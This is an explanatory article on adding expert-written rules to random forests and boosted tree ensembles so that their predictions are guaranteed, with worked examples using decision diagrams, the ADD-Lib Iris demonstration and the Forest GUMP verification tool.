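# Combining random forests and other learned ensembles with expert-written rules to guarantee predictions

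## Why a learned ensemble comes without guarantees

A tree ensemble is a machine learning model that combines many decision trees into one classifier. The two common kinds are the random forest, whose trees vote on the class, and the boosted tree ensemble, which adds up its trees' scores. Both work on tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements (the features) and the model assigns the row to a class, such as "high risk" or "low risk". The people who use such a model often know something about the right answer before training. A doctor may know that a certain finding rules out a diagnosis, and an engineer may know that a machine must not run above a certain temperature. An expert rule expresses this knowledge in a form that a computer can apply, as a condition on the input and the prediction that the condition requires or forbids.

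Training an ensemble on examples does not ensure that it obeys an expert-written rule. A guarantee here means a statement about predictions that holds for every input in a stated set, tested or not. *ADD-Lib* (Gossen, Murtovi and colleagues, 2019) describes the random forest as a purely heuristic method that gives no guarantees, and adds that expert knowledge can give hard guarantees, but only where people understand the problem well enough. Researchers have tried to get guarantees by joining hand-written rules to a trained ensemble, proving properties of the ensemble, filtering its inputs or correcting its outputs, and editing the model or constraining its training.

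Tree ensembles are still among the strongest models for tabular data, though they no longer lead clearly. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with default settings on 1,815 data sets. A boosted tree model was best on 31.6% of them, a neural network on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a model pretrained on synthetic tables, on 34.5%. In *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison on 142 data sets, pretrained models were competitive or led on tables of up to 100,000 rows, while tree-based models and conventionally trained neural networks led on larger ones.

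### How the trees grow and how they predict

A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, such as "x < 3". Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction.

The training algorithm starts with all the examples in one group. It tries out features and thresholds and keeps the split that makes the two new groups as uniform as possible. To measure this for a numerical target, it squares each training value's distance from its group's average and adds up the squares over both groups, as *A new mixture model for spatiotemporal exceedances with flexible tail dependence* (2026) describes. The split with the smallest total is the best. The algorithm then splits the new groups in the same way until they reach a minimum size. Each final group, or leaf, predicts the average of its training values or, for classes, the most common class.

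A single tree easily fits its training data too closely. A random forest counters this by growing many trees that differ from one another. The algorithm trains each tree on its own bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the training data and containing the same number of rows. Because some rows are drawn more than once, each tree is trained on only about 63% of the distinct rows (*Spatial prediction of environmental processes using random forests*, 2026). The algorithm also considers only a random subset of the features at every split.

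Murtovi (2025), in *Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles*, has a forest small enough to work through by hand. It has two features, x and y, three classes and three trees:

- Tree 1 votes B if x < 3, and otherwise A.
- Tree 2 votes C if y < 2, and otherwise B.
- Tree 3 votes A if x is 5 or more. Below that, it votes C if y < 5 and B if not.

For the input x = 4, y = 6, the votes are A, B and B, so the forest predicts B. The vote counts form a class vector, a list with one number per class, which here is [1, 2, 0]. When two classes tie, a fixed order of the classes breaks the tie.

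Boosted trees are trained one after another, each to correct the errors that the earlier trees still make. Their leaves hold scores instead of classes. In Murtovi's example with two classes, three trees return 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 for some input. The logistic function turns their sum, 0.3, into a probability of about 0.57, and the model predicts the positive class because this exceeds 0.5. With more than two classes, each class has its own set of trees, and the model predicts the class with the highest total.

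Random forests and boosted ensembles are trained very differently, but the finished models have a similar form. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, write both as f(x) = p(t₁(x) + … + t_B(x)), where t₁, …, t_B are the trees and p is a final processing step that divides the sum by B for a forest and leaves it unchanged for boosting. An argument about what a trained ensemble can or cannot do therefore usually applies to both.

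### Where the training data run out

The splitting criterion depends on the training rows and nothing else. A rule that no row happens to illustrate has no effect on it.

Suppose a plant has ten records of a pump. In six of them the pump ran normally, at 20 to 60 degrees and 1 to 4 bar. In the other four, at 80 to 95 degrees and 6 to 9 bar, the operators had to stop it. If a stop counts as 1 and a normal run as 0, the average is 0.4, and the squared distances from it add up to 4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4² = 2.4. Splitting the records at either 5 bar or 70 degrees reduces this sum to zero, because each group then contains only stops or only normal runs. The algorithm therefore makes just one of these splits, say the one on pressure, and stops. The finished tree predicts "run" whenever the pressure is below 5 bar.

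Suppose a seal fails, the temperature climbs to 200 degrees and the pressure drops to 2 bar. The tree never tests the temperature, so it predicts "run" from the same leaf, and with the same apparent certainty, as for a cool pump at 2 bar. This violates a rule that any engineer would have written down, that the pump must never run above 100 degrees. The set of inputs that satisfy a rule's condition is its rule region. This rule's region contains no training rows, which is why the tree can fit all ten records perfectly and still violate the rule.

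A forest does not solve this problem. If the algorithm draws one of the two features at random for each split, about half the trees will test the temperature and half the pressure, so the vote at 200 degrees and 2 bar will be close to evenly divided. Such a divided vote is not a reliable warning, because it does not always occur. If the algorithm can consider both features at every split, and the software settles ties in favour of the pressure, all the trees agree on the wrong answer. More records from normal operation would not help either.

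*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) explains that trees with constant leaves extrapolate flat, meaning that an input gets its leaf's value however far it lies from the examples that shaped that leaf. A random forest that predicts a number is still guaranteed to stay within the range of values in its training data, because it averages leaf values that are themselves averages of those values. Boosted trees don't have this guarantee because they add their trees' scores together.

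### What a clean test shows

A trained model is usually judged by its performance on test cases it did not see in training. Suppose a model never violates a rule in n independent test cases. Medical statistics has a standard way to interpret such a result, because drug trials often find no cases of a feared side effect. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n. Any higher rate would make n clean cases less than 5% likely, so 3/n is an upper limit on the violation rate at 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30.

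With n = 3,000, the limit is 0.001. That is useful, but it still allows up to one violation per thousand predictions. To lower the limit to one in a million, a tester would need three million clean cases.

For an expert rule, the relevant n is the number of test cases inside the rule's region, which is often much smaller than the test set. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for age groups in drug trials, and a rule region is a subgroup. If 60 of the 3,000 test cases fall inside the region, the limit for the violation rate there is 3/60, or 5%. In the pump example, no test case from normal operation would fall inside the region, so the test gives no limit there. The overall limit of 0.001 still holds, but only because pumps at 200 degrees hardly ever occurred in the plant's past.

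The second condition is that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test cases. *Beyond IID* describes two people who hold the same table of bank transactions. One wants to find fraud among past transactions, so a randomly chosen test set represents her task fairly. The other wants to stop fraud in new transactions as they arrive, so he has to test on transactions from after the training period. A random test set would make his model look better than it is, because it mixes later transactions into the training data. The same 3,000 clean cases could therefore support the 3/n limit for the first task but not the second.

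### Checking the model itself

Training does not supply guarantees, but a trained tree ensemble is simple enough that one can often prove things about it afterwards. Each tree divides the input space into boxes and gives one constant answer per box. Overlaying the trees divides the infinitely many possible inputs into finitely many smaller boxes, and the whole ensemble is constant inside each of them.

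Murtovi's three-tree forest splits x at 3 and 5 and y at 2 and 5, which makes nine boxes. The table lists the three votes and the resulting prediction for each box.

| | x < 3 | 3 ≤ x < 5 | x ≥ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y < 2 | B, C, C: predicts C | A, C, C: predicts C | A, C, A: predicts A |
| 2 ≤ y < 5 | B, B, C: predicts B | A, B, C: tie, predicts A | A, B, A: predicts A |
| y ≥ 5 | B, B, B: predicts B | A, B, B: predicts B | A, B, A: predicts A |

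The rule "if y < 2, never predict B" holds for every input with y < 2, because the top row of the table contains only C, C and A. The rule "if x < 3, never predict C" fails, because the forest predicts C in the top left box, for example at x = 1, y = 1. Formal verification means finding either a proof that a property holds for all inputs in a domain or an input that violates it. A test could easily miss the tie in the middle box, where each of the three classes has one vote and the forest predicts A only because A comes first in the order of classes.

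Both rules are pointwise properties, meaning that one input and its prediction are enough to show whether the model has violated them. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani use another pointwise property, plausibility of range, which requires every output to lie between stated limits.

A relational property compares the predictions for two or more inputs. One example is monotonicity. In every row of the table, the number of votes for A goes from 0 to 1 to 2 as x increases, so increasing x never reduces A's votes. Establishing this requires comparing the boxes along each row. Robustness against noise is also relational. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define it as f(x) = f(x + δ) for every input x and every disturbance δ whose components are all smaller than a margin ε. The small forest fails this test because at y = 6 it predicts B for x = 4.9 and A for x = 5.1. Any classifier that predicts more than one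 class over a continuous range of inputs must fail somewhere, since there has to be a border between the classes. A usable robustness requirement therefore has to specify the inputs around which it should hold.

The difference matters when adding a rule, because a component that processes one input at a time can catch a pointwise violation when it happens but may miss a relational one. Each of the two predictions in a relational violation may look reasonable by itself.

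Real ensembles have far more than nine boxes. The number of boxes can grow with the product of the trees' leaf counts, which makes proofs hard for large ensembles. Even a successful proof covers only one trained model. Retraining moves the thresholds, so the model has to be checked again. The proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that range and noise properties alone will generally not make a system safe.

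A third kind of guarantee, besides the statistical limit and the proof about one model, comes from how the system is built. In an override, the expert rule sets the prediction throughout its region regardless of the learned model's output, so the rule still holds after any amount of retraining.

### Decision diagrams

A table of boxes is impractical with more than a few features. Much of the work on combining forests with rules instead uses decision diagrams, which are more compact.

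A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a function whose variables and result are all yes or no. It looks like a decision tree, except that branches can meet again. Three conventions make it compact: every path tests the variables in the same order and each at most once, identical parts appear only once, and a test is removed if both its branches lead to the same place. For example, the diagram for "x₁ and x₂, or x₃" needs only three tests. It tests x₁ first. If x₁ is 0, it goes straight to testing x₃. If x₁ is 1, it tests x₂. If x₂ is 1, the result is true, and if x₂ is 0, the result depends on the same x₃ test.

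An algebraic decision diagram (ADD) has the same form, but its end nodes can hold other values, such as integers or class vectors, together with operations on those values. Gossen and colleagues compare the Boolean function with the integer function x₁ * x₂ + x₃, which replaces "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition. Its possible results are 0, 1 and 2. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the result can still be 1 or 2, depending on x₃, so this diagram needs a fourth test.

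Nobody has to draw that diagram by hand. An operation on the end values extends to whole diagrams, a step known as lifting. If f and g are diagrams and • is any operation on their values, the lifted operation produces a new diagram with (f • g)(x) = f(x) • g(x) for every x. The algorithm goes through both diagrams at once in their common order. Let f be the diagram for x₁ * x₂ and g the diagram for x₃:

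1. If x₁ = 0, f has already reached its end value 0. Adding 0 to both ends of g gives a test of x₃ with the results 0 and 1.
2. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, f is again 0. The algorithm meets the same pair as in step 1 and reuses the result.
3. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, f is 1, and adding it to the ends of g gives a test of x₃ with the results 1 and 2.

The sum has four tests and three end values, whereas a full tree over three variables would have seven tests and eight ends. The fixed order lets the algorithm move through both diagrams in step. It also makes the result unique, because for a given order every such function has exactly one smallest diagram, a known theorem stated in *Algebraic aggregation of random forests* (Gossen and Steffen, 2021). Two smallest diagrams with the same order therefore represent the same function only if they are identical.

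The theorem assumes that the variables are independent, but the tests in a forest are not. Any input with x < 5 also has x < 6, so a diagram may contain a path where x < 5 is true and x < 6 is false, which no input can follow. Such infeasible paths do not change the predictions, but they make the diagram larger than necessary.

To apply this to a forest, one replaces each leaf with a class vector, so that a vote for A becomes [1, 0, 0], and adds the trees with lifted addition. For x = 4, y = 6, the small forest gives [1, 0, 0] + [0, 1, 0] + [0, 1, 0] = [1, 2, 0]. A last operation replaces each vector with its winning class. Gossen and Steffen show that this operation must wait until all the trees have been added. In this example, the count after two trees is [1, 1, 0], and picking a winner at that point would select A by the tie rule. Tree 3's vote for B could then only produce another tie,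 and the forest would wrongly predict A.

The addition works for any diagram with class vectors at its ends, so an expert can write one by hand and add it to the forest's diagram, or multiply the two. Gossen and colleagues tried this on a forest that classifies iris flowers.

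## An Iris forest combined with a hand-written decision diagram

The Iris data set, a common teaching example in machine learning, contains four measurements (sepal and petal length and width) for 150 flowers of three species, Setosa, Versicolor and Virginica. Gossen and colleagues combined a forest of three trees trained on these data with a decision diagram of the kind an iris expert might draw by hand. They wanted to enforce at least some guarantees and so "regain control over the prediction behavior".

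Their library, ADD-Lib, does the calculations on the diagrams. They built a browser-based drawing tool on top of it that requires no programming. The expert first declares the features and the classes. She then draws diagrams whose tests compare a feature with a number and whose end nodes hold a weight for each class. Finally, she draws a calculation that combines the diagrams, for example by adding or multiplying them.

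### The demonstration step by step

The tool's main operations on class vectors are addition, multiplication and normalisation. Addition and multiplication treat each class separately, so [1, 2, 0] * [1, 0, 1] = [1, 0, 0]. Normalisation divides a vector by the sum of its entries, which turns vote counts into shares of the vote. For example, norm([1, 2, 0]) = [1/3, 2/3, 0].

With the classes in the order Setosa, Versicolor, Virginica, the demonstration runs as follows:

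1. Each learned tree becomes a diagram with class vectors at its ends, such as [1, 0, 0] for Setosa.
2. The expert draws a fourth diagram. One path ends in [8, 0, 0], a weight of 8 for Setosa. All other paths end in [0, 0, 0], because the expert does not want to influence the prediction there.
3. The tool adds the three learned diagrams, which gives the vote count for every possible flower.
4. It normalises the result, so that each end node holds shares of the vote.
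5. It adds the expert's diagram. The species with the largest total is the prediction.

Suppose the expert's path has a single test, "petal length < 2.5 cm". This threshold is illustrative but realistic, because in the Iris data the longest Setosa petal measures 1.9 cm and the shortest petal of the other two species measures 3 cm. *Large Random Forests* (Gossen and Steffen, 2019) gives "petal length < 2.45" as an example of a test in a forest trained on the same data. The table shows the calculation for two invented flowers.

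| | Petal length 2.2 cm | Petal length 4.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Votes of the three trees | [1, 2, 0] | [0, 2, 1] |
| After normalisation | [0.33, 0.67, 0] | [0, 0.67, 0.33] |
| Expert's vector | [8, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 0] |
| Total | [8.33, 0.67, 0] | [0, 0.67, 0.33] |
| Prediction | Setosa | Versicolor |

The forest alone would have classified the first flower as Versicolor, but the expert's weight changes the prediction to Setosa. The forest's prediction for the second flower does not change.

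Gossen and colleagues say that the weight of 8 gives the expert's diagram the same influence as eight decision trees, which is true before normalisation. Normalisation makes the votes of the whole forest add up to 1, however many trees it has, so the expert's diagram then counts as much as eight entire forests.

The tool can also turn the final diagram into a JavaScript program. Gossen and colleagues put this program into a web page where a user enters the four measurements and gets a predicted species. They report no accuracy for the combined classifier and no user study, so the demonstration shows how to build such a classifier, but not how well it predicts or whether experts can draw correct diagrams with the tool.

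### How large the weight must be

Gossen and colleagues do not work out how large a weight the expert needs, but a short calculation gives the answer. Let f_k(x) be the share of the trees that vote for class k on input x. Inside its region, the expert rule adds a weight w to its class c. Class c then wins on x exactly when f_c(x) + w is larger than f_d(x) for every other class d, or in other words when

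w > f_d(x) − f_c(x) for every d ≠ c.

The right-hand side is class d's lead over class c. For c to win throughout the region, w must exceed the largest lead any other class has over c anywhere in the region.

For a given forest, this number can be small. Murtovi's forest has the classes A, B and C. If we add the rule "if y < 2, predict B", its region consists of three boxes, with the votes B, C, C; A, C, C; and A, C, A. C leads B by one vote out of three in the first box and by two in the second, and A leads B by two in the third. The largest lead is 2/3, so a weight of 0.7 is enough.

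Retraining could produce a forest with a larger lead, but the lead can't exceed 1 because the shares are at least 0 and add up to 1. It reaches 1 only when every tree votes for the same wrong class. Any weight above 1 therefore guarantees the prediction for every forest, whatever its size or training data. The weight of 8 in the demonstration is well above what a single rule needs.

A weight of exactly 1 is not enough, because a unanimous vote for another class then produces a tie. Implementations handle ties differently. Murtovi's forest picks the first class in a fixed order. The circuit in *Efficient Majority Voting in Digital Hardware* (2021) picks the class with the highest number. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026), a tied input belongs to several classes at once. A guarantee should not depend on how ties are handled, since someone may change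 that without considering the rule.

Weights below 1 turn the rule into a recommendation. With w = 0.5, the forest overrides the rule wherever another class leads the rule's class by more than half of the votes, and the rule determines the prediction wherever the lead is smaller. An expert may want this if she trusts the forest when its trees largely agree. The rule no longer guarantees the prediction for the whole region, unless no lead in the particular forest reaches 0.5.

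Normalisation makes the threshold independent of the forest's size. Without it, the largest possible lead is the number of trees, so a weight of 8 is certain to win only if the forest has seven trees or fewer. If 60 trees in a forest of 100 vote for Versicolor and 40 for Setosa, adding 8 gives Setosa only 48 votes, and Versicolor still wins. In a forest of 10,000 trees, the largest size that Gossen and Steffen tested, eight extra votes matter only when the result is almost tied. Someone who enlarged the forest to improve its accuracy would lose the guarantee without noticing.

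Boosted trees can produce negative scores, and their scores can add up to zero. Normalisation then fails because it divides by the sum. Converting the scores to probabilities instead avoids this. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so any weight above 1 is again sufficient.

### Rules that contradict each other

A single diagram cannot contradict itself, because each input follows one path to one end node, but several expert diagrams added together can contradict each other.

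Suppose a second expert gives Versicolor a weight of 8 for every flower whose petals are more than 1 cm wide. A flower with petals 2.2 cm long and 1.1 cm wide satisfies both experts' rules, and their vectors add up to [8, 8, 0]. If the forest's shares are [0.33, 0.67, 0], the total is [8.33, 8.67, 0], and the prediction is Versicolor. With shares of [0.67, 0.33, 0], it would be Setosa. Because the experts' weights are equal, the forest's shares determine which of these two classes is predicted. Neither expert's choice is guaranteed, but the two rules together still exclude Virginica, whose total can be at most 1.

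Rules that agree also add up. If a third expert's rule also assigns 8 to Setosa for this flower, the vectors sum to [16, 8, 0], and Setosa wins whatever the forest predicts. This amounts to a majority vote among the experts, which they may not have intended.

For a rule to always take precedence over the rules ranked below it, its weight must exceed their combined weight plus the forest's maximum lead of 1. With the weights 2, 3 and 4, the two weaker rules have a combined weight of 5 and can outweigh the strongest one. The weights 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on avoid this. The weights below 2ᵏ add up to 2ᵏ − 2, so together with the forest they can contribute at most 2ᵏ − 1 against the rule with weight 2ᵏ. The highest-ranking rule that applies to an input therefore always wins, even if all the lower-ranking rules and all the trees favour the same other class.

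One can also build the order of precedence into the program. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) combines a black-box model with two sets of learned rules, one for the positive class and one for the negative class. The classifier tries the positive rules first, then the negative rules if no positive rule applies, and uses the black-box model only if no rule applies. It therefore classifies any input that satisfies both a positive and a negative rule as positive.

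Others require that the experts resolve the conflicts beforehand. Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, a method for retraining a model so that it follows expert rules more closely, list three ways of doing so, and each has a counterpart in a decision diagram:

- The experts remove the overlap from both rules. The expert vector there becomes [0, 0, 0], and the forest chooses freely among all the classes.
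- They create a new rule for the overlap that mixes the two predictions. The corresponding vector could be [4, 4, 0], which limits the forest to two classes.
- They discuss the case and agree on one prediction. Only this option guarantees a particular class in the overlap.

All of this requires that someone has noticed the conflict. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) describes how to find every conflict automatically. Two rules have a negative overlap if they make different predictions and can apply to the same input. For each pair of rules with different predictions, a solver searches for an input that satisfies both conditions. For example, a rule for weights below 85 overlaps with a rule for weights above 80, but not with one for weights above 90. The user can also supply background knowledge, such as that an unemployed person cannot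 have a salary above 50,000. The solver then ignores overlaps that contain only impossible inputs.

Siala and colleagues applied their check to rule sets that two software packages, Orange and Boomer, had learned from data. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, about 50% overlapped in the Orange rule sets, which averaged 175 rules, and 99% overlapped in the Boomer rule sets. They expected the high figure for Boomer because it is a boosting method, which gets its accuracy by adding up many overlapping rules. A short list written by hand may well contain fewer conflicts than either, and it is easy to check because ten rules form only 45 pairs.

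In ADD-Lib, an expert can look for conflicts by adding up the expert diagrams before including the forest. A conflict appears as an end node with more than one positive weight, such as [8, 8, 0], and the path to that node describes the inputs on which the experts disagree. She has to ignore infeasible paths.

### Ruling out a class

Sometimes an expert can only rule out a species. Suppose she is sure that a flower with petals less than 1 cm wide is not a Virginica (again an illustrative threshold). She can express this in a diagram that ends in [1, 1, 0] for flowers with such narrow petals and in [1, 1, 1] for all others, which the tool multiplies with the forest's diagram. For a flower with narrow petals, votes of [0, 1, 2] become [0, 1, 0], and the prediction changes from Virginica to Versicolor. Gossen and colleagues include multiplication in their tool but do not use it in the Iris demonstration.

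This kind of veto fails when all the trees vote for a forbidden class. Multiplying [0, 0, 3] by [1, 1, 0] leaves [0, 0, 0], a tie among all three species. If the software then normalises the vector, it divides zero by zero. Otherwise, the prediction depends on how the software breaks ties. A program that picks the first class would predict Setosa, for which no tree voted. A program that picks the highest-numbered class, as the hardware design does, would predict Virginica, which the expert had ruled out.

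Subtraction, which the tool also offers, avoids the problem. If the expert subtracts 2 from the normalised share of the forbidden class, a unanimous vote for Virginica becomes [0, 0, 1] − [0, 0, 2] = [0, 0, −1], which leaves Virginica below both permitted species. The threshold is again 1. A share is never larger than 1, so subtracting more than 1 makes the forbidden class negative, while the permitted classes stay at 0 or above. This works as long as at least one class is still permitted. If the permitted classes tie at 0, the expert should name a default among them, because the forest gives no basis for choosing.

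If an expert combines vetoes with rules that require a class, the order of operations matters. Suppose one rule gives Setosa a weight of 8 and a veto by multiplication forbids Setosa for the same flower. If the tool adds before it multiplies, the veto removes the weight of 8 and Setosa cannot win, provided another species has at least one vote. If the tool multiplies before it adds, Setosa wins.

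### The same guarantee from an if-statement

With a weight above 1 and no conflicting rules, the combined Iris classifier makes the same predictions as a two-line program that returns Setosa if the petal length is below 2.5 cm and the forest's prediction otherwise. Below 2.5 cm, the weight ensures that Setosa gets the most votes. At other petal lengths, the expert diagram adds zeros and normalisation divides all the votes by the same number, so the order of the classes does not change.

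One can also build this program directly as a decision diagram. Gossen and Steffen convert trees into diagrams with an operation called ite, short for "if-then-else". For a test p and two diagrams f and g, ite(p, f, g) produces a diagram that equals f where p is true and g where p is false. Setting p to "petal length < 2.5", f to the constant Setosa and g to the forest's final diagram gives the override without any weights. Since every function has only one smallest diagram for a given order of tests, this produces the same diagram as adding a weight and picking the winner, as long as infeasible paths have not been removed from either diagram.

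Adding diagrams therefore gives no stronger guarantee than placing an ordinary if-statement in front of the forest. For someone who needs only the guarantee, the if-statement is simpler, and it has no weight that could be too small.

The diagram replaces a forest and a separate list of rules with a single structure. A person or a program can examine it as a whole, for example to check which predictions are possible in a certain region. Gossen and Steffen obtained a diagram with only 1,267 nodes from a forest of 10,000 trees trained on the Iris data. Classifying a flower took about seven steps on average, 99.98% fewer than with the original forest. These figures are for the forest alone, without an expert's diagram. They also depend on removing infeasible paths, without which the method would hardly have worked for more than about 100 trees.

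Class vectors also allow combinations that a simple if-statement does not express, such as a weight of 0.5 or a rule that narrows the choice to two species. To use them, the expert has to store the version of the forest's diagram that still contains the vote shares, not just the winning classes.

### The effect on accuracy

An override changes a prediction only if the input is in the rule's region and the forest disagrees with the rule. If the rule is correct for every case in the region, each change replaces a wrong prediction with a right one, so accuracy cannot fall. The same is true of weights below 1, which make fewer of these changes, and of a veto that is always correct, because it removes only wrong predictions.

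A rule with exceptions changes the overall accuracy by r × (t − a), where r is the share of all cases inside the region, t is the share of those cases for which the rule is right, and a is the forest's accuracy on them. Suppose 10% of cases fall inside the region and the forest is right on 98% of them. A rule without exceptions then raises the overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while a rule that is right 95% of the time lowers it by 0.3 points.

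Data alone can rarely show that a rule has no exceptions. In the Iris data, the region "petal length < 2.5 cm" contains all 50 Setosa flowers and no others. By the rule of three, 50 cases without an exception are compatible with an exception rate of up to 6%. The expert's confidence must come from another source, such as botanical knowledge about the species.

*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) measured how applying rules strictly affects accuracy. In the paper's system, a user edits a rule that describes a trained model's behaviour. For example, the user might raise the age limit from 26 to 30 in a rule that approves loans for applicants over 26 who have a master's degree and an income above 50,000. For an applicant aged 28, a "soft" version of the system changes the age to 25 and runs the model again, while a "hard" version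 rejects the application without running the model again.

Daly and colleagues simulated such edits on four data sets, using a logistic regression instead of a forest and rules that an algorithm had learned from all the data. The soft version was usually more accurate than the hard one, except on tic-tac-toe, where the hard version was more accurate than both the soft version and the model alone. The rules of the game determine exactly who has won, and the learned rules were 99.2% accurate there, compared with 90.3% to 97.6% on the other data sets. In another experiment, Daly and colleagues trained the model on only 2% of the data, and the hard version quickly overtook a competing model that they kept retraining on newly labelled examples. Both results fit the formula, since a strict rule helps most when t is high or a is low.

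Alkan and colleagues tested the same system with random forests and rules that they had deliberately altered. Their score combines agreement with the rules inside the rules' regions and ordinary predictive performance outside them. The hard version lowered this score by an average of 0.215 on a breast cancer data set and 0.153 on a mushroom data set, while the soft version raised it by only 0.001 on each. A pure override could not have lowered the score, because it would have agreed with the rules completely inside their regions and left all other predictions as they were. The loss therefore probably comes from changes outside the regions. In the loan example, the edited rule covers only applicants over 30, yet the system also changes the prediction for the applicant aged 28. An expert diagram with zeros outside its region leaves the predictions there unchanged.

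The formula also shows that the size of the region matters. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) calls the share of inputs that the rules handle in a combined classifier its "transparency", and found it hard to control when an algorithm learns the rules. On a data set about incomes, the share jumped from 0 to about one half when a training parameter reached roughly 0.01. A hand-written rule has a fixed region, so the share depends only on which inputs arrive.

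The share can even be zero in the available data, as in the pump example. Adding the temperature rule would not change the accuracy on the plant's records, but it would prevent the pump from running at 200 degrees.

The rule guarantees nothing outside its region. "If the petal is shorter than 2.5 cm, predict Setosa" does not prevent the forest from predicting Setosa for a flower with petals 6 cm long. To prevent that, the expert needs a second rule that forbids Setosa for long petals. The first rule can also make predictions change suddenly at the edge of its region, so that two almost identical flowers with petals of 2.49 and 2.51 cm get different predictions even if the forest would have given them the same one.

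Even inside the region, the guarantee applies only to the measurements the classifier receives, which may not match the flower. If someone measures a petal at 4.1 cm but types 1.4, the classifier is certain to predict Setosa, even if the other three measurements would have led every tree to vote for Versicolor.

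## Forest GUMP: turning a forest into one diagram and checking it

An override guarantees a prediction by construction, but the person who builds it may choose too small a weight, mistype a threshold or overlook another rule that contradicts it. If the forest and the rules form a single decision diagram, a program can search the diagram for such mistakes.

Murtovi, Bainczyk and colleagues (2023) present Forest GUMP (Generalized, Unifying Merge Process), a web tool that trains a random forest, converts it into one equivalent diagram and checks that diagram. Users upload a data set or pick one of six examples, then choose the number of trees and a random seed. The tool can export the diagram as a Java, C++ or Python program, so users can run the same classifier they checked.

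### From three trees to one diagram

Murtovi and colleagues demonstrate the conversion on an Iris forest of three trees, which have 39 nodes in total:

1. The tool replaces each leaf with a class vector and adds the trees one by one. The resulting diagram has 83 nodes, because it stores the exact vote count for every combination of answers.
2. It removes the paths whose tests contradict each other, which leaves 43 nodes.
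3. It replaces each vote count with the winning class and merges the parts that have become identical. The final diagram has 18 nodes.

The small forest with features x and y goes through the same stages. The counts below are for a diagram that tests x < 3, x < 5, y < 2 and y < 5, in that order.

| | Iris forest | Small forest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trees | 39 nodes | 11 nodes |
| Sum of the class vectors | 83 nodes | 19 nodes |
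| Without contradictory paths | 43 nodes | 15 nodes |
| Winning classes only | 18 nodes | 8 nodes |

The majority vote has to come last, as the tie in the small forest showed. Even the winners of two complete forests do not determine the winner of the combined forest. Suppose two forests of five trees vote [3, 2, 0] and [0, 2, 3] for classes A, B and C on the same input. The first forest predicts A and the second C, but the ten trees together vote [3, 4, 3] and predict B.

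The tool can remove contradictory paths after every addition, however, which keeps the diagram small while it grows.

### Removing contradictory paths

A node of the diagram can be written as (p, t, u), where p is its test, t is the part of the diagram that follows a "yes" and u is the part that follows a "no". The removal function, λ′, works its way down from the top. It keeps a path condition, pc, which joins all the answers given so far with "and". At each node there are three cases:

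- If pc implies p, the answer must be "yes". The function drops the test and returns λ′(t, pc).
- If pc implies ¬p (not p), the answer must be "no". The function drops the test and returns λ′(u, pc).
- Otherwise, both answers are possible. The function keeps the test and returns (p, λ′(t, pc ∧ p), λ′(u, pc ∧ ¬p)).

An end node stays as it is. At the top no test has been answered yet, so pc starts as "true".

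In the small forest, the function keeps the first test, x < 3. On the "yes" side, it drops the next test, x < 5, because any x below 3 is also below 5. It keeps y < 2, and after a "yes" there it drops y < 5 for the same reason. Eight of the diagram's twelve paths remain.

Deciding whether pc implies a test is easy because each test compares one feature with a number. Murtovi stores one interval per feature. If x is at least 3 and below 5, the interval is [3, 5), and the test x < 6 must be true. The running time depends on how many possible paths the diagram has.

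One drawback of removing contradictory paths is that the diagram is no longer unique, even for a fixed order of tests. Murtovi and colleagues converted one forest twice, first removing contradictory paths after each addition and then only at the end. The two diagrams made the same predictions but had different structures. Removal can also add nodes, because two branches that used to share a part may need different versions of it afterwards.

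### Checking a requirement

To check a requirement, the user provides a precondition, which describes a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which lists the classes permitted for them. The tool then runs λ′ with the precondition as the initial path condition. This removes paths that are impossible under the precondition and leaves a diagram of the forest's behaviour on those inputs alone.

Next, the tool replaces each permitted class with "true" and every other class with "false". If the diagram shrinks to a single "true", the requirement holds for every input that satisfies the precondition. Otherwise, any path to "false" describes inputs that violate the requirement.

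The published example uses a three-tree Iris forest. The precondition is a petal length below 5.3 cm and a petal width below 1.67 cm, and the permitted classes are Setosa and Versicolor. The diagram shrinks to "true", so the forest never predicts Virginica for such a flower. This result holds for all measurements in the region, including combinations not found among the 150 flowers in the data set. The diagram before the last replacement also shows that the forest predicts Setosa in this region whenever the petal is shorter than 2.45 cm.

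The same method can test robustness around one input. The small forest predicts B for x = 4, y = 6. If the precondition lets both features vary by less than 0.9, B is the only possible prediction. If they may vary by up to 1.5, the check fails and returns a path with x ≥ 5, where the forest predicts A. This works because fixing one input turns robustness from a relational property into a pointwise one. The check does not prove robustness around every input, or monotonicity, because those properties compare predictions for two inputs that can both vary.

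### Comparing two classifiers

Murtovi and colleagues check whether two classifiers are equivalent by combining their diagrams with a lifted operation that returns "true" where the predicted classes are equal and "false" where they differ. Comparing the diagrams node by node is not enough, because diagrams with different structures may make the same predictions. Once they remove contradictory paths, the combined diagram is a single "true" node if the classifiers are equivalent. If not, the paths to "false" describe all the inputs on which the classifiers disagree.

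They used this to confirm that their two versions of the same forest were equivalent. They also compared a forest of two trees with the same forest after adding a third, which shows exactly what the third tree changes. In the small forest, for example, tree 3 changes the prediction in three of the nine boxes:

- from B to C where x < 3 and y < 2,
- from A to C where 3 ≤ x < 5 and y < 2,
- from A to B where 3 ≤ x < 5 and y ≥ 5.

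### Checking a forest with an expert rule

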